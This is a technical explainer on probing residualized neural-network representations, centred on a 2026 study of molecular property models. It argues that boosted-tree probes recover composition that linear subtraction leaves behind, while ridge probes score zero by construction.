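# Why nonlinear probes recover a removed signal from residualized representations, and when linear probes are safer

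## Probes, residuals and chemical composition

Probing tests what information a trained neural network carries in its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A researcher records the activations for many inputs, trains a small separate predictor, called a probe, on them, and measures how well the probe recovers some property of the inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the inner workings of neural networks, lists probes among the most widely used tools in the field.

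Probing developed in language research. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces it to two studies from 2015 that tried to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent words. Alain and Bengio proposed the same idea for image networks a year later. Probing is newer in chemistry. Steier (2026), in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, probed ten networks that predict properties of molecules. The property of interest was correlated with a simpler variable, a problem that can arise in any probing study. Steier took the common approach of subtracting the simpler variable from the activations and probing the remainder. However, some probes may still recover the variable from the remainder.

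### Representations and probes

The network under study is frozen, meaning its training is over and its weights no longer change. An input's representation is the list of activations it produces at a chosen layer. Steier took 2,000 molecules from QM9, a public collection of about 134,000 small organic molecules, and recorded each network's final-layer activations. Steier then averaged these over the atoms in each molecule to get one vector per molecule, between 128 and 1,008 numbers long depending on the network.

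A probe is a small model that predicts a chosen property, the target, from these vectors. Only the probe is trained at this stage, so a good score shows that the vectors contain information about the target but, as Belinkov points out, not that the original network uses that information for its own task.

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

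ŷ = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Here x₁ to x_d are the activations, the w's are the weights the probe learns, and ŷ is its prediction. Raising one activation by a given amount always shifts the prediction by the same amount, whatever the other activations are.

### Scoring a probe

For numerical targets the usual score is R², which compares the probe's squared errors with those of someone who ignores the activations and always guesses the mean:

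R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the probe) / (sum of squared errors of the mean)

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and always guessing the mean gives 0. Values in between give the share of the target's variance that the probe explains. Despite its name, R² can be negative, and it has no lower limit. In an example from scikit-learn's *r2_score* documentation, the true values are 1, 2 and 3. Predicting 2 every time gives an R² of 0. Predicting 3, 2, 1 gives squared errors that add up to 8, compared with 2 for the mean, so R² is 1 − 8/2 = −3.

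Scores just below zero are common and have the same interpretation as a score of zero. A probe that falls back on a constant guess predicts roughly the mean target value of the training molecules. That mean differs slightly from the test molecules' mean, so the probe scores slightly below zero.

The score has to come from molecules that the probe did not see in training. scikit-learn's *Cross-validation* explains that a predictor that merely memorized its training labels would score perfectly on them but predict nothing useful on new data. Cross-validation is the standard way to test on unseen molecules without giving up much training data. In the five-fold version, the researcher splits the molecules into five parts, trains on four and scores on the fifth, repeats this until each part has been the test set once, and averages the five scores. Steier ran this procedure with 30 random seeds.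 Any other quantity estimated from the data, including the coefficients of a subtraction, should also come from the training parts alone, because otherwise information about the test molecules leaks into the result.

### Ridge regression and boosted trees

Ordinary least squares chooses the weights of a linear predictor so that the sum of squared errors is as small as possible. With hundreds of activations, many of which rise and fall together, this becomes unstable: small random errors in the target can swing the weights a long way. Ridge regression steadies them by adding a penalty on their size. It minimizes

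(sum of squared errors) + α × (sum of squared weights)

and a larger α pulls the weights closer to zero. Steier offered the probe 20 values of α, from 0.001 to 1,000,000, and let cross-validation choose. The penalty changes which weights win. The prediction remains a weighted sum plus a constant, so a ridge probe is a linear probe.

A decision tree makes a series of cuts, each of which compares one activation with a threshold and sends the molecule left or right. After the last cut, it predicts the average target of the training molecules that ended up in the same group. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* describes the standard fitting procedure, which searches all the activations and thresholds for the cut that most reduces the error, then repeats the search within each resulting group. The fitted function is flat between cuts and jumps at each one.

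Gradient boosted trees add up the outputs of many small trees, each a crude predictor on its own. For squared error, the procedure starts from the mean of the target, fits a small tree to the remaining errors, adds the tree's output to the prediction, and repeats. A tree can cut on one activation and then on another, so the effect of the first can depend on the value of the second. According to scikit-learn's *Ensembles*, trees with h levels of cuts can capture interactions among up to h features. A large enough sum of trees can approximate curves, thresholds and products that no weighted sum of the raw activations could express.

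Researchers disagree about how much of this flexibility a probe should have. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give the usual argument for limiting it, which is that a very flexible probe may succeed regardless of the representation, while a linear probe is unlikely to be solving the task itself. Pimentel and colleagues, whose work Belinkov reviews, argued that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a representation holds. Both positions are reasonable for an untouched representation, but subtracting something from it first complicates the choice.

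### Why remove composition

A molecule's properties depend on which atoms it contains and how they are arranged. Ethanol and dimethyl ether both have the formula C₂H₆O, but the oxygen is at the end of the carbon chain in ethanol and between the two carbons in dimethyl ether. At room temperature, ethanol is a liquid and dimethyl ether is a gas. Molecules with the same formula but different structures are called structural isomers, and any difference in their properties must come from how their atoms are arranged.

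Across a varied set of molecules, though, the formula alone goes a long way. Steier fitted linear regressions on nothing but composition to four properties in QM9:

| Property | What it measures | Variance explained by composition alone |
|---|---|---|
| Polarizability | how easily an electric field distorts the molecule's electron cloud | 87% |
| Zero-point vibrational energy | the energy of vibration left at absolute zero | 70% |
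| HOMO-LUMO gap | the energy between the highest filled and lowest empty electron orbitals | 39% |
| Dipole moment | how unevenly electric charge is spread over the molecule | 20% |

A probe that predicts polarizability from raw activations with an R² of 0.87 may have recovered only the molecule's formula. The score would then be very weak evidence that the network represents molecular structure. One response is to report a composition baseline next to the probe's score. *Atom-JEPA* (2026), a study of a model for three-dimensional atomic systems, does this with a baseline labelled "Composition + size". Steier went further and removed composition from the activations before probing them.

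That requires writing composition as numbers. By default, Steier uses six per molecule, called the composition features, or z. Five are element fractions, which give the shares of the molecule's atoms that are carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen and fluorine. QM9 contains no other elements. The sixth is the atom count, rescaled to have mean zero and standard deviation one across the dataset. Without it, ethene (C₂H₄) and cyclopropane (C₃H₆) would have the same features, since both are one third carbon and two thirds hydrogen.

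A property is compositional, in this chemical sense, if the elements present and their proportions fully determine it. This sense is unrelated to compositionality in language, where the meaning of a sentence builds on the meanings of its words.

Average atomic mass is a clean example. It is the mass of the molecule divided by its number of atoms, which is the same as multiplying each element's fraction by that element's atomic weight and adding up. Methane, CH₄, has one carbon atom and four hydrogens, so its fractions are 0.2 and 0.8. With the weights from CIAAW's *Abridged Standard Atomic Weights*, the official international table, the average is

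0.2 × 12.011 + 0.8 × 1.008 = 3.209

Ethanol and dimethyl ether have the same average atomic mass, 5.119, because they contain the same atoms in different arrangements. Average atomic mass is the sum of each element's fraction multiplied by its atomic mass. Since the elements' atomic masses are the same for every molecule, a linear regression on the element fractions z predicts the average without error.

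### Subtracting a known variable

Residualization removes from each activation whatever a linear regression on z can predict. For one activation x and one known feature z,

r = x − (a + bz)

where least squares picks the constant a and the slope b that make the squared values of r as small as possible over the training data. What is left, r, is the residual. With six composition features, bz becomes a sum of six terms, and every activation gets its own set of coefficients. A representation of 128 activations needs 128 such regressions, and its residual is again a vector of 128 numbers. Researchers also call this projecting z out.

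Steier writes the operation without a separate constant. None is needed because the five fractions in z add up to one for every molecule, so a weighted sum of them can already produce a constant.

Each residual activation averages zero over the data used to fit the regression, so a probe trained on the residuals needs its own intercept to match the target's average reliably. Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021), in *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE, MAE, MAPE*, mention a missing intercept as one cause of negative R². When Steier left the intercept out as a test, the ridge probes' scores for the HOMO-LUMO gap fell to about −28. With the intercept restored, the same residuals gave positive scores.

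Least squares also guarantees that the residual has zero correlation with every composition feature on the data used for the fit. The residual can still depend on composition nonlinearly.

### Uncorrelated and independent

Two variables are uncorrelated if the best-fitting straight line for predicting one from the other is flat. They are independent if knowing one doesn't change the probabilities for the other. Independent variables with finite variance are always uncorrelated, but uncorrelated variables can still be dependent, as an example with only three values can show.

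Let z be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let a single activation be x = z². The mean of z is 0. The product xz equals z³, which also averages 0, so the correlation between x and z is zero. Least squares accordingly finds a slope b of 0 and a constant a of 2/3, the mean of x. Residualization does nothing except shift x down by 2/3:

| z | x = z² | r = x − 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1/3 |
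| 0 | 0 | −2/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

The value of r determines whether z is zero, and a decision tree can recover this with one split. A linear probe trained to predict z from r gives the same prediction for every r, because the best-fitting line is flat.

A tree would not fully recover z either, because z = −1 and z = 1 leave the same residual, so the sign is lost. Recovering the sign would take a second activation whose residual differs between the two values. Real representations have a hundred activations or more, and there is no reason to expect the activations of a network trained on molecules to depend only linearly on composition.

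Average atomic mass is a hard test of residualization because it is a weighted sum of element fractions, the kind of quantity the subtraction is meant to remove. After Steier projected composition out, ridge probes scored about zero on average atomic mass, as expected, but gradient boosted trees trained on the same residuals scored between 0.68 and 0.95.

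## The average atomic mass experiment

Steier used average atomic mass to decide which kind of probe to trust. In the wider study, posted in March 2026 and later revised, Steier measures how much information different networks' representations contain about a molecule's geometry, the arrangement of its atoms. Steier removes composition from the representations, probes the residual and counts the score as geometric information. If the probe can recover composition from the residual, the score overstates how much geometric information is there.

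### The networks

The revised study covers ten networks, three trained to predict the HOMO-LUMO gap and seven trained to predict energy. In most of them, each atom has its own vector, which the network updates several times using the vectors of nearby atoms. ANI-2x instead describes each atom's surroundings with functions that its designers chose by hand.

The mass experiment includes six networks, two of which use an architecture called MACE. One of these is a public model trained on the energies and forces of millions of structures. The other is one of two models that Steier trained on QM9 energies, for 30 and 97 passes through the data. Steier does not specify which of the two the mass result belongs to. The experiment leaves out both versions of PaiNN, one of which has the highest geometric score in the study.

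### From activations to a score

For each network, Steier starts with the averaged activations of 2,000 molecules and their six composition features. The rest happens inside five-fold cross-validation:

1. Set aside 400 molecules for testing and keep 1,600 for training.
2. Fit the regressions on composition, using the training molecules only.
3. Subtract the fitted part from each representation, for training and test molecules alike.
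4. Train a ridge probe or boosted trees on the training residuals, and score the predictions for the 400 test molecules.

In matrix form, with the representations in X and the composition features in Z, the coefficients and the residual are

β = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀX

residual = X − Zβ

Steier calls the residual the geometric part of the representation, which assumes that everything left after a linear regression on composition is information about geometry.

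When Steier fitted the coefficients on all 2,000 molecules instead of only the training molecules, ridge scores for the HOMO-LUMO gap fell by 0.04 on average and by 0.069 for ViSNet. Steier attributes the drop to the wider fit also removing some geometric signal. The ranking of the networks stayed the same.

In the study's main results, ridge probes predicted the HOMO-LUMO gap from the residuals with an R² between 0.081 and 0.533 when the coefficients were fitted fold by fold. The residuals contain some structural information, since a simple linear classifier could use them to tell which of two isomers has the larger gap.

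### Scores on average atomic mass

Average atomic mass is a control target because composition determines it exactly. If the residual held only geometric information independent of composition, every probe should score about zero.

These are the scores from the revised version:

| Network | Training target | Activations per molecule | Ridge R² | Boosted trees R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE pretrained | energy and forces | 256 | −0.003 | 0.95 |
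| ANI-2x | energy | 1,008 | −0.002 | 0.93 |
| ViSNet | HOMO-LUMO gap | 128 | −0.003 | 0.89 |
| SchNet | energy | 128 | −0.003 | 0.85 |
| MACE QM9 | energy | 640 | −0.003 | 0.71 |
| DimeNet++ | energy | 128 | −0.003 | 0.68 |

Ridge scores about zero on all six networks. Least squares guarantees this, apart from small differences between training and test molecules. The trees do far better than a constant guess on every network. An R² of 0.95 leaves 5% of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is about 22% of the target's standard deviation (the square root of 0.05). At an R² of 0.68, it is about 57%. Steier gives no error bars for these scores, but random variation between splits could not plausibly explain such a large gap between the probes.

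The number of activations does not explain the differences between networks. ViSNet and DimeNet++ both have 128 activations but score 0.89 and 0.68, while MACE QM9 has five times as many and scores only 0.71. Comparing the two MACE models does not isolate the effect of training data either, because Steier trained them on different molecules and also recorded their activations at different points in the network.

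The trees can predict average atomic mass for unseen molecules from the residual. But it would be a mistake to interpret their score as a measure of geometric information, which is how the study interprets scores on its other targets.

Suppose trees scored 0.60 on the HOMO-LUMO gap, which depends partly on composition, from the same residuals. Some of that score could come from structural information and some from composition that the trees had recovered, and the score alone would not show how much came from each. The split is obvious for average atomic mass because that property depends only on composition.

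### Two versions of the control

Steier reported the mass experiment in both versions of the study, and both give the trees' range as 0.68 to 0.95. The scores behind that range changed a great deal:

| Network | Original version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| MACE pretrained | 0.677 | 0.95 |
| ANI-2x | 0.953 | 0.93 |
| DimeNet++ | 0.705 | 0.68 |
| ViSNet | 0.581 above ridge | 0.89 |
| SchNet | 0.432 above ridge | 0.85 |
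| MACE QM9 | not included | 0.71 |

Pretrained MACE moved from the bottom of the range in the original version to the top in the revised one. ANI-2x was at the top in the original version, and DimeNet++ is at the bottom in the revised one. The two ranges match after rounding by coincidence, so the match should not count as a replication.

The original figures for ViSNet and SchNet are the trees' score minus the ridge score. If ridge scored about zero, as it should, the trees scored about 0.58 and 0.43, both below the range Steier quoted. For SchNet's trees to have reached 0.68, ridge would have had to score about 0.25 on a target it should not be able to predict. The original range therefore seems to leave out the two weakest results.

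The procedure also changed between versions. Steier's original describes ridge probes without an intercept, while the revised version uses one. Without an intercept, ridge would normally score far below zero on average atomic mass, because the target's mean is many times larger than its spread. Gaps of 0.43 and 0.58 are too small for such a score, so Steier probably centred the target first or used an intercept for this control.

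The original projection was probably fitted on all the molecules at once. Its stored geometric score for pretrained MACE on the HOMO-LUMO gap was 0.292, close to the 0.295 that the revised version gets with a projection fitted that way. With a projection fitted fold by fold, the revised version gets 0.364. Steier writes that all the revised results use the fold-by-fold projection. An appendix note lists one older comparison as an exception, but the mass table has no such note.

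A single change of procedure seems unlikely to explain the new mass scores, because it would have had to raise the scores for MACE, ViSNet and SchNet by 0.27 to 0.42 while lowering those for ANI-2x and DimeNet++ by about 0.02. Different tree settings might do this if some residuals were much harder to read than others, but the settings are public only for the original version, which used 100 trees with a maximum depth of four. A tree of that depth can make up to four cuts in a row and sort molecules into at most 16 groups. Steier's list of fixed settings for the revised version includes the folds, seeds and ridge penalties, but not the tree settings.

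Steier also tried 36 combinations of tree settings, but on another target, so that sweep cannot show how much the mass scores depend on the settings. A shallower or more heavily constrained set of trees might recover less of the signal, and a larger set might recover more.

Steier explains a different discrepancy. The original version reported a geometric score of about 0.78 for pretrained MACE on the HOMO-LUMO gap, and the revised version reports 0.364. The higher score came from subtracting composition from the target and then probing the full representation, which still contained composition. That error is unlikely to explain the original mass scores, because subtracting composition from average atomic mass would leave a target of zero for every molecule.

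The basic finding still holds, because in both versions the trees beat ridge by a wide margin on every network Steier reports. However, the exact scores for individual networks are not reliable enough to support a claim like "the residual of pretrained MACE contains more hidden composition information than SchNet's."

### Steier's explanation

Steier attributes the trees' success to nonlinear functions of composition that remain in the residual after the linear subtraction. Trees can combine these functions to rebuild the element fractions, which determine average atomic mass.

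This is plausible, since the networks themselves are nonlinear. Geometry and composition are also related in ways that a linear regression may miss. For example, a carbon chain that closes into a ring has two fewer hydrogens than the open chain, so an activation that responds to rings carries some information about the formula.

But Steier did not test the explanation separately from the result it explains. The subtraction can also put composition into the residual, even after shuffling the activations among the molecules has removed any real connection to composition. Either process, or both, could produce high tree scores. The mass experiment shows that trees can predict a compositional property from the residual, but not how the information got there.

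The evidence is also narrower than the warning in the study's abstract, which covers nonlinear probes in general. The mass table compares ridge with one kind of nonlinear probe, on one target and one sample of small molecules. Neural networks and kernel methods can also fit curves, so they may well show the same problem, but the effect could be quite different in size.

Steier's practical advice is the same whether composition survived the subtraction or was introduced by it, because in either case a tree probe's score on the residual cannot be credited to geometry without a further check. In the original version, Steier recommends using linear probes as the primary metric and reporting nonlinear results only alongside an explicit control. In the revised version, Steier keeps linear probes as the primary metric and uses the mass experiment to justify relying on them exclusively, though an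 appendix still gives neural-network scores on the HOMO-LUMO gap.

I think the original wording is better.

### Beyond molecules

Steier also warns that any study applying nonlinear probes to residualized or concept-erased representations "risks the same inflation". Concept erasure is the broader family of methods for editing a representation so that some class of probes can no longer predict a chosen variable. When Steier replaced ordinary residualization with LEACE, a linear concept-erasure method, ridge scores for the HOMO-LUMO gap changed by only 0.012 on average. The comparison used only ridge, so it doesn't show how the change would affect trees.

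*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of human preferences for creative work, provides stronger evidence for the extension. The researchers used LEACE to erase a concept from a language model's representation, a vector of 4,096 numbers, and then tested how well probes could still detect it. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 by chance. A linear probe scored 0.47 and a neural network scored 0.96. So the problem also occurs outside chemistry, with probes other than boosted trees and with removal methods other than ordinary residualization.

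In the same study, Spangher and colleagues also found that little signal was left to recover when the residual was a single number instead of a long vector. That makes sense if a flexible probe needs to combine many activations, each with a different trace of the erased concept.

A flexible probe can recover a removed signal even when the residual is a single number. In *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, Weon and Kang (2026) subtracted surface features, such as length and word overlap, from the scores that automated systems give to text. Each example has one score, so its residual is one number. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, the subtraction raised a flexible probe's score on the removed signal from 0.581 to 0.827. It did not raise the probe's score on their question-answering datasets.

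Leftover signal alone does not easily explain the rise in the flexible probe's performance on SNLI. If subtraction had merely failed to remove everything, we would expect the probe to do about as well as before or somewhat worse, but it did considerably better. Weon and Kang therefore treat low correlation as evidence about one linear relationship and do not draw conclusions from it about what a nonlinear predictor could find.

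Steier's generalization looks too broad for forms of concept erasure that aim to stop nonlinear probes as well as linear ones. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests such a method with a neural network, a kernel classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier, each trained from scratch on the erased representations. In a dataset of short biographies, the three probes identified gender with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy, against 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. They still identified the person's profession about three quarters of the time.

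On one of two other datasets, all three probes stayed within a percentage point of the majority baseline. On the other, the nearest-neighbour classifier reached 57.3% against a baseline of 50.1%, so some of the concept was still recoverable. None of the three probes used boosted trees, and removal that works against one kind of nonlinear probe may not work against another.

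## Why a linear probe scores zero on the removed signal

On average atomic mass, Steier's ridge probes had to score about zero because of how least squares works, whatever the network.

### The proof

Least squares picks the coefficients that make the squared residuals as small as possible. Suppose a residual activation still rose and fell with the carbon fraction. Adding a small multiple of the carbon fraction to the fitted part would shrink the squared residuals further, so the coefficients could not have been the best ones. At the best coefficients, the products of each residual activation with each composition feature therefore sum to zero over the molecules used for the fit. Putting the formula for β into the residual, R = X − Zβ, gives the same result for all activations and features at once:

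ZᵀR = ZᵀX − ZᵀZ(ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀX = ZᵀX − ZᵀX = 0

The five element fractions add up to one, so each residual activation also sums to zero across the samples. Because its mean is zero, a zero sum of products means zero covariance.

Average atomic mass is a weighted sum of the composition features, y = Zc, where c holds the five atomic masses and a zero for the atom count. A linear probe predicts b + Rw, a constant plus a weighted sum of residual activations. Since no residual activation is correlated with any composition feature, no weighted sum of the activations is correlated with any weighted sum of the features. The cross term in the squared error disappears, which leaves

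sum of squared errors = Σ(y − b)² + Σ(Rw)²

The second term cannot be negative, so using the residual activations cannot reduce the error. The error is lowest when their weights are zero and b is the mean of y, which gives an R² of exactly 0 on the training molecules. Ridge also penalizes large weights, so its weights are zero for every value of α.

Four made-up molecules, each with one composition feature z and one activation x, illustrate the arithmetic. The best-fit line for x is 1.2 + 1.2z, and the target is 2z + 1.

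| z | x | Fitted value | Residual r | Target y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.4 | −0.4 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.8 | −0.8 | 7 |

The residuals sum to zero, and so do their products with z. A probe that predicts 4 + wr, where 4 is the target's mean, has squared errors that add up to 20 + 2.8w². Any nonzero weight w makes the prediction worse.

### Why held-out scores are slightly negative

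A probe with zero weights predicts the training mean for every test molecule, so its score is slightly below zero. Žliobaitė and Tatti (2016) calculated this effect for leave-one-out cross-validation, where each test set is a single item, in *A note on adjusting R² for using with cross-validation*. With n items, predicting the training mean scores 1 − (n/(n − 1))², whatever the variance of the target. For 2,000 molecules, that is about −0.001.

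Five-fold cross-validation gives a slightly lower score, because each fold's R² uses the mean of only 400 test molecules. That mean differs by chance from the mean of the 1,600 training molecules, and the expected squared difference is (1/1,600 + 1/400) times the target's variance. The expected score of a constant guess is therefore about

−(1/1,600 + 1/400) ≈ −0.003

This is the score Steier reports for five of the six networks. Rounding or a different set of splits could explain ANI-2x's −0.002.

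*The out-of-sample R²* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) avoids the offset by changing the baseline. It compares the predictor with a guess of the training mean, whose expected squared error is (n + 1)/n times the target's variance for n training items. Always guessing that mean then scores zero, and a negative score means the predictor did worse than ignoring the features.

### Linear guardedness

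The proof so far concerns squared error. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, where they introduced the erasure method of that name, proved a broader result for variables that sort inputs into categories, such as the gender of the person described in a biography. They showed that these conditions are equivalent:

- Every activation has zero covariance with every category label, where a label is 1 for members of the category and 0 for everyone else.
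- The average representation is the same in every category.
- No linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss.

A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two predictions is never higher than the average of their losses. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, are both convex. The last condition on the list is linear guardedness. A representation linearly guards a variable if no linear predictor can use the representation to predict the variable better than a constant guess does.

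A linear predictor's average output over a category equals its output at the category's average representation, so if all the categories have the same average representation, they also have the same average output. Because the loss is convex, replacing the individual outputs with this average cannot raise the expected loss. Some constant guess therefore does at least as well as the predictor, which is why equal averages imply guardedness. Conversely, if the average representations differed, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy could use the difference to beat the best constant guess.

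For numerical variables such as element fractions, Belrose and colleagues restrict the result to squared error. The restriction is necessary because a linear predictor can reduce absolute error even when the covariance is zero. Suppose an activation is 1 for three molecules with z values of 0, 0 and 3, and −1 for three molecules whose z values are all 1. Both groups have a mean of 1, so the covariance is zero. The best constant guess under absolute error is 1, for a total error of 4. A linear predictor can guess 0 for the first group and 1 for the second, which lowers the total to 3. The guarantee covers ridge probes scored by R² because ridge regression and R² both use squared error, but it would not cover a linear probe trained to minimize absolute error.

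### Conditions on the target and the probe

For a linear probe to score zero, the target has to be a weighted sum of the features in z. Total molecular mass also depends only on composition, but it is the average atomic mass multiplied by the atom count, and linear regression on z does not remove such products.

Whether a target qualifies also depends on how the researcher encodes composition. Steier repeated the analysis of the HOMO-LUMO gap with three other feature sets: raw element counts, fractions without the atom count, and indicators of which elements are present. The ranking of the networks stayed the same, but pretrained MACE's score ranged from 0.325 with raw counts to 0.430 with presence indicators. Average atomic mass is a weighted sum of the fractions but a ratio of the counts, and presence indicators do not determine it. With counts or indicators, a ridge score above zero on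 average atomic mass would therefore not indicate a faulty subtraction. The features in these two sets also don't sum to a fixed number, so the subtraction needs an intercept to make the residuals average zero.

The probe also needs an intercept. Without one, its predictions are off by roughly the target's mean on every molecule, which lowers R² by the square of the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation. In Steier's intercept test on the HOMO-LUMO gap, R² dropped by between 28.1 and 28.3 for all four networks, whether Steier fitted the projection fold by fold or on all the molecules. The mean gap is about 5.3 standard deviations from zero, so we would expect a drop of about 28 if the missing mean were the only problem.

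An intercept is the same number for every molecule, so it cannot help a probe tell one composition from another. Steier left it out of the first version of the study, mistakenly reasoning that because the element fractions add up to one, an intercept would let some information about composition back in.

### Fitting on the training molecules

Least squares guarantees zero covariance only over the molecules used for the fit. If those are the 1,600 training molecules, the probe finds no linear trace of composition during training. If the fit uses all 2,000, the covariance is zero over the full set but usually not within the training and test sets separately. Any chance covariance in the training set then comes with one in the test set that has the opposite sign and is four times as large, because the test set has a quarter as many molecules. A probe that learns the chance pattern therefore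 does worse on the test set than one that learned nothing.

Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, found this kind of bias when they predicted gender from brain scans while controlling for brain size. Removing brain size from the whole dataset made the predictions worse than expected, and in some scenarios significantly worse than chance. The bias disappeared when they removed brain size separately within each fold. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice*, which controlled for brain size and age, also found that fold-by-fold removal gave scores closer to performance on new data. Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022), in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, recommend estimating the coefficients on the training data and applying them to the test data, because a joint fit makes the two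 sets dependent.

Steier's scores for the HOMO-LUMO gap follow this pattern. When the projection was fitted on all the molecules instead of fold by fold, ANI-2x's score fell from 0.331 to 0.276 and SchNet's from 0.262 to 0.238. ViSNet's score fell by either 0.069 or 0.023, because Steier gives its fold-by-fold score as 0.513 in one comparison and 0.467 in another.

The reversed covariance is a better candidate for the main cause of the drops in R² that Steier found than lost geometric signal, which is Steier's explanation. Both fits remove the same six features, and coefficients from 1,600 randomly chosen molecules should be close to those from 2,000, so lost geometric signal is probably not the main cause. Composition explains 39% of the variance in the HOMO-LUMO gap, so a probe can fit the training data better by using chance traces of composition. If the 128 activations were uncorrelated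 and the probe had no ridge penalty, the reversal would lower R² by about 0.06. This is only a rough estimate, because real activations are correlated and ridge shrinks the weights, but it is about the size of the drops Steier found.

### Subtracting from the representation

A researcher can subtract a known variable from the representation, from the target, or from both. *Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI* treats these as separate choices, with three options for the brain data and two for the trait to be predicted. The proof above requires subtraction from the representation.

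The first version subtracted composition only from the target and reported a score of 0.78 for pretrained MACE on the HOMO-LUMO gap. The composition left in the representation, which Steier blames for this score, cannot fully explain it. Removing the linear effect of composition from the target leaves the two uncorrelated, so composition in the activations does not help a linear probe predict the target.

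The scale of the score probably matters more. When Steier removed composition from both the representation and the target, pretrained MACE scored 0.644, but that is a share of the 61% of variance left in the target. Crediting the probe with the 39% that composition explains as well gives

0.39 + 0.61 × 0.644 ≈ 0.78

which matches the first version's figure. It looks as if the reported score included the variance explained by composition, the very thing Steier meant to exclude.

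Correcting the error reversed the study's main comparison. In the first version, pretrained MACE scored highest at 0.78, compared with 0.440 for ViSNet, and Steier concluded that MACE's type of architecture separates geometry from composition best. When composition is subtracted from both networks' representations in the same way, ViSNet scores 0.444 and MACE 0.295.

### What a score of zero establishes

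A ridge score of about zero on average atomic mass is a useful check on the code. If the composition features were in a different order from the molecules, for example, the subtraction would leave most of the linear signal, and ridge would probably recover it. A missing intercept would push the score far below zero.

We can learn very little about the network from this score, though, because algebra guarantees it for any representation, including one that stores composition in full as squares and products of the element fractions. Steier accurately describes the result as confirming the removal of linear composition signal, but it is not evidence that the composition information is gone.

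The check also does not cover scores from a different calculation. In the first version, ridge scored between −0.005 and −0.003 on average atomic mass, as it should, but the 0.78 for MACE was wrong because Steier had computed it without using the residuals.

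## Nonlinear traces of the signal that survive linear removal

Steier attributes the trees' high scores in predicting average atomic mass to nonlinear functions of composition that remain after the subtraction. Splitting an activation into its parts shows how these functions can survive.

An activation x is in general the sum of three parts:

x = (a + bz) + g(z) + e

A representation x can be split into three parts: a least-squares line in the signal z, a nonlinear function g(z), and a remainder e. The function g(z) is the average of x at each value of z minus the line's value there. The remainder e is other information, which averages zero at every value of z. Residualization subtracts the line and leaves g(z) + e. If the average of x follows a curve, g(z) is not zero, and a flexible probe can use it to recover z.

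### One activation in full

Suppose a signal z is 0, 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the activation contains only x = z³. The mean of z is 1.5 and the mean of x is 9. Regressing x on z by least squares gives a slope of 44/5 = 8.8 and a constant of 9 − 8.8 × 1.5 = −4.2.

| z | x = z³ | Fitted value, −4.2 + 8.8z | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4.2 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.6 | −3.6 |
| 2 | 8 | 13.4 | −5.4 |
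| 3 | 27 | 22.2 | 4.8 |

The residuals add up to zero, and so do their products with z (0, −3.6, −10.8 and 14.4), so the covariance is zero. A linear probe can do no better than predict 1.5 every time, which gives an R² of 0.

But all four residuals are different, so each one identifies its value of z. A decision tree that cuts at 0, then at −4.5 and 4.5, puts each residual in its own group and predicts z exactly, for an R² of 1.

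The standard fitting procedure would produce a slightly different tree. Cutting at 0 puts z = 1 and z = 2 in one group and z = 0 and z = 3 in the other. Both groups average 1.5, so this cut alone does not reduce the squared error. The procedure would instead cut at 4.5 first, which isolates z = 3 and lowers the total squared error from 5 to 2. It would then need two more levels of cuts to separate the other three values, for a total of three levels, and Steier's original settings allowed four.

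The fitted line explains 82% of the variance in x, but the residual after subtracting it still determines z completely. The variance left in a residual is therefore a poor guide to how much a flexible probe can recover from it.

### Combining partial clues

Real activations also contain other information, which blurs the residuals. In the example, the residuals for z = 0 and z = 3 differ by only 0.6, so a little extra variation would make them hard to tell apart.

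Suppose the blurring is so bad that a probe can only tell whether the residual is positive or negative. A positive residual then means 0 or 3, and a negative one means 1 or 2. Since both pairs average 1.5, even a tree scores an R² of 0 from this activation alone.

The residual of a second activation can identify z. This activation is 0 when z is 0 or 1, and 10 when z is 2 or 3. Its fitted line is −1 + 4z, which leaves a different residual for each value of z (1, −3, 3 and −1, in order).

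| z | Sign of first residual | Sign of second residual |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | + | + |
| 1 | − | − |
| 2 | − | + |
| 3 | + | − |

The second sign alone gives an R² of 0.2, because it separates z values of 0 and 2, which average 1, from values of 1 and 3, which average 2. The two signs together identify z exactly.

A probe must use both signs jointly to reach an R² of 1. If every tree in a boosted sum could make only one cut, R² would stay at 0.2, because no further cut on either sign alone would reduce the remaining errors. A tree with two levels can reach 1 by cutting on the second residual and then on the first.

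Boosting extends this to many activations. The first trees cut on the activations with the clearest traces of z, and later trees tend to add cuts that separate molecules the earlier trees did not separate. A tree with four levels has up to 15 cuts, so the 100 trees in Steier's original settings could make 1,500.

### Many activations, few composition features

A probe can also reduce the blurring by combining many activations. Suppose 100 activations contain the same nonlinear trace of z, with a variance of 1, and each also contains unrelated information with a variance of 25. The trace makes up only about 4% of the variance of any one activation. If the unrelated parts are independent, averaging all 100 activations reduces the unrelated variance to 0.25, and the trace then makes up 80% of the variance of the average. A neural network can compute this average directly, and a large sum of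 trees can approximate it. Real activations share some of their unrelated information, so the gain would be smaller.

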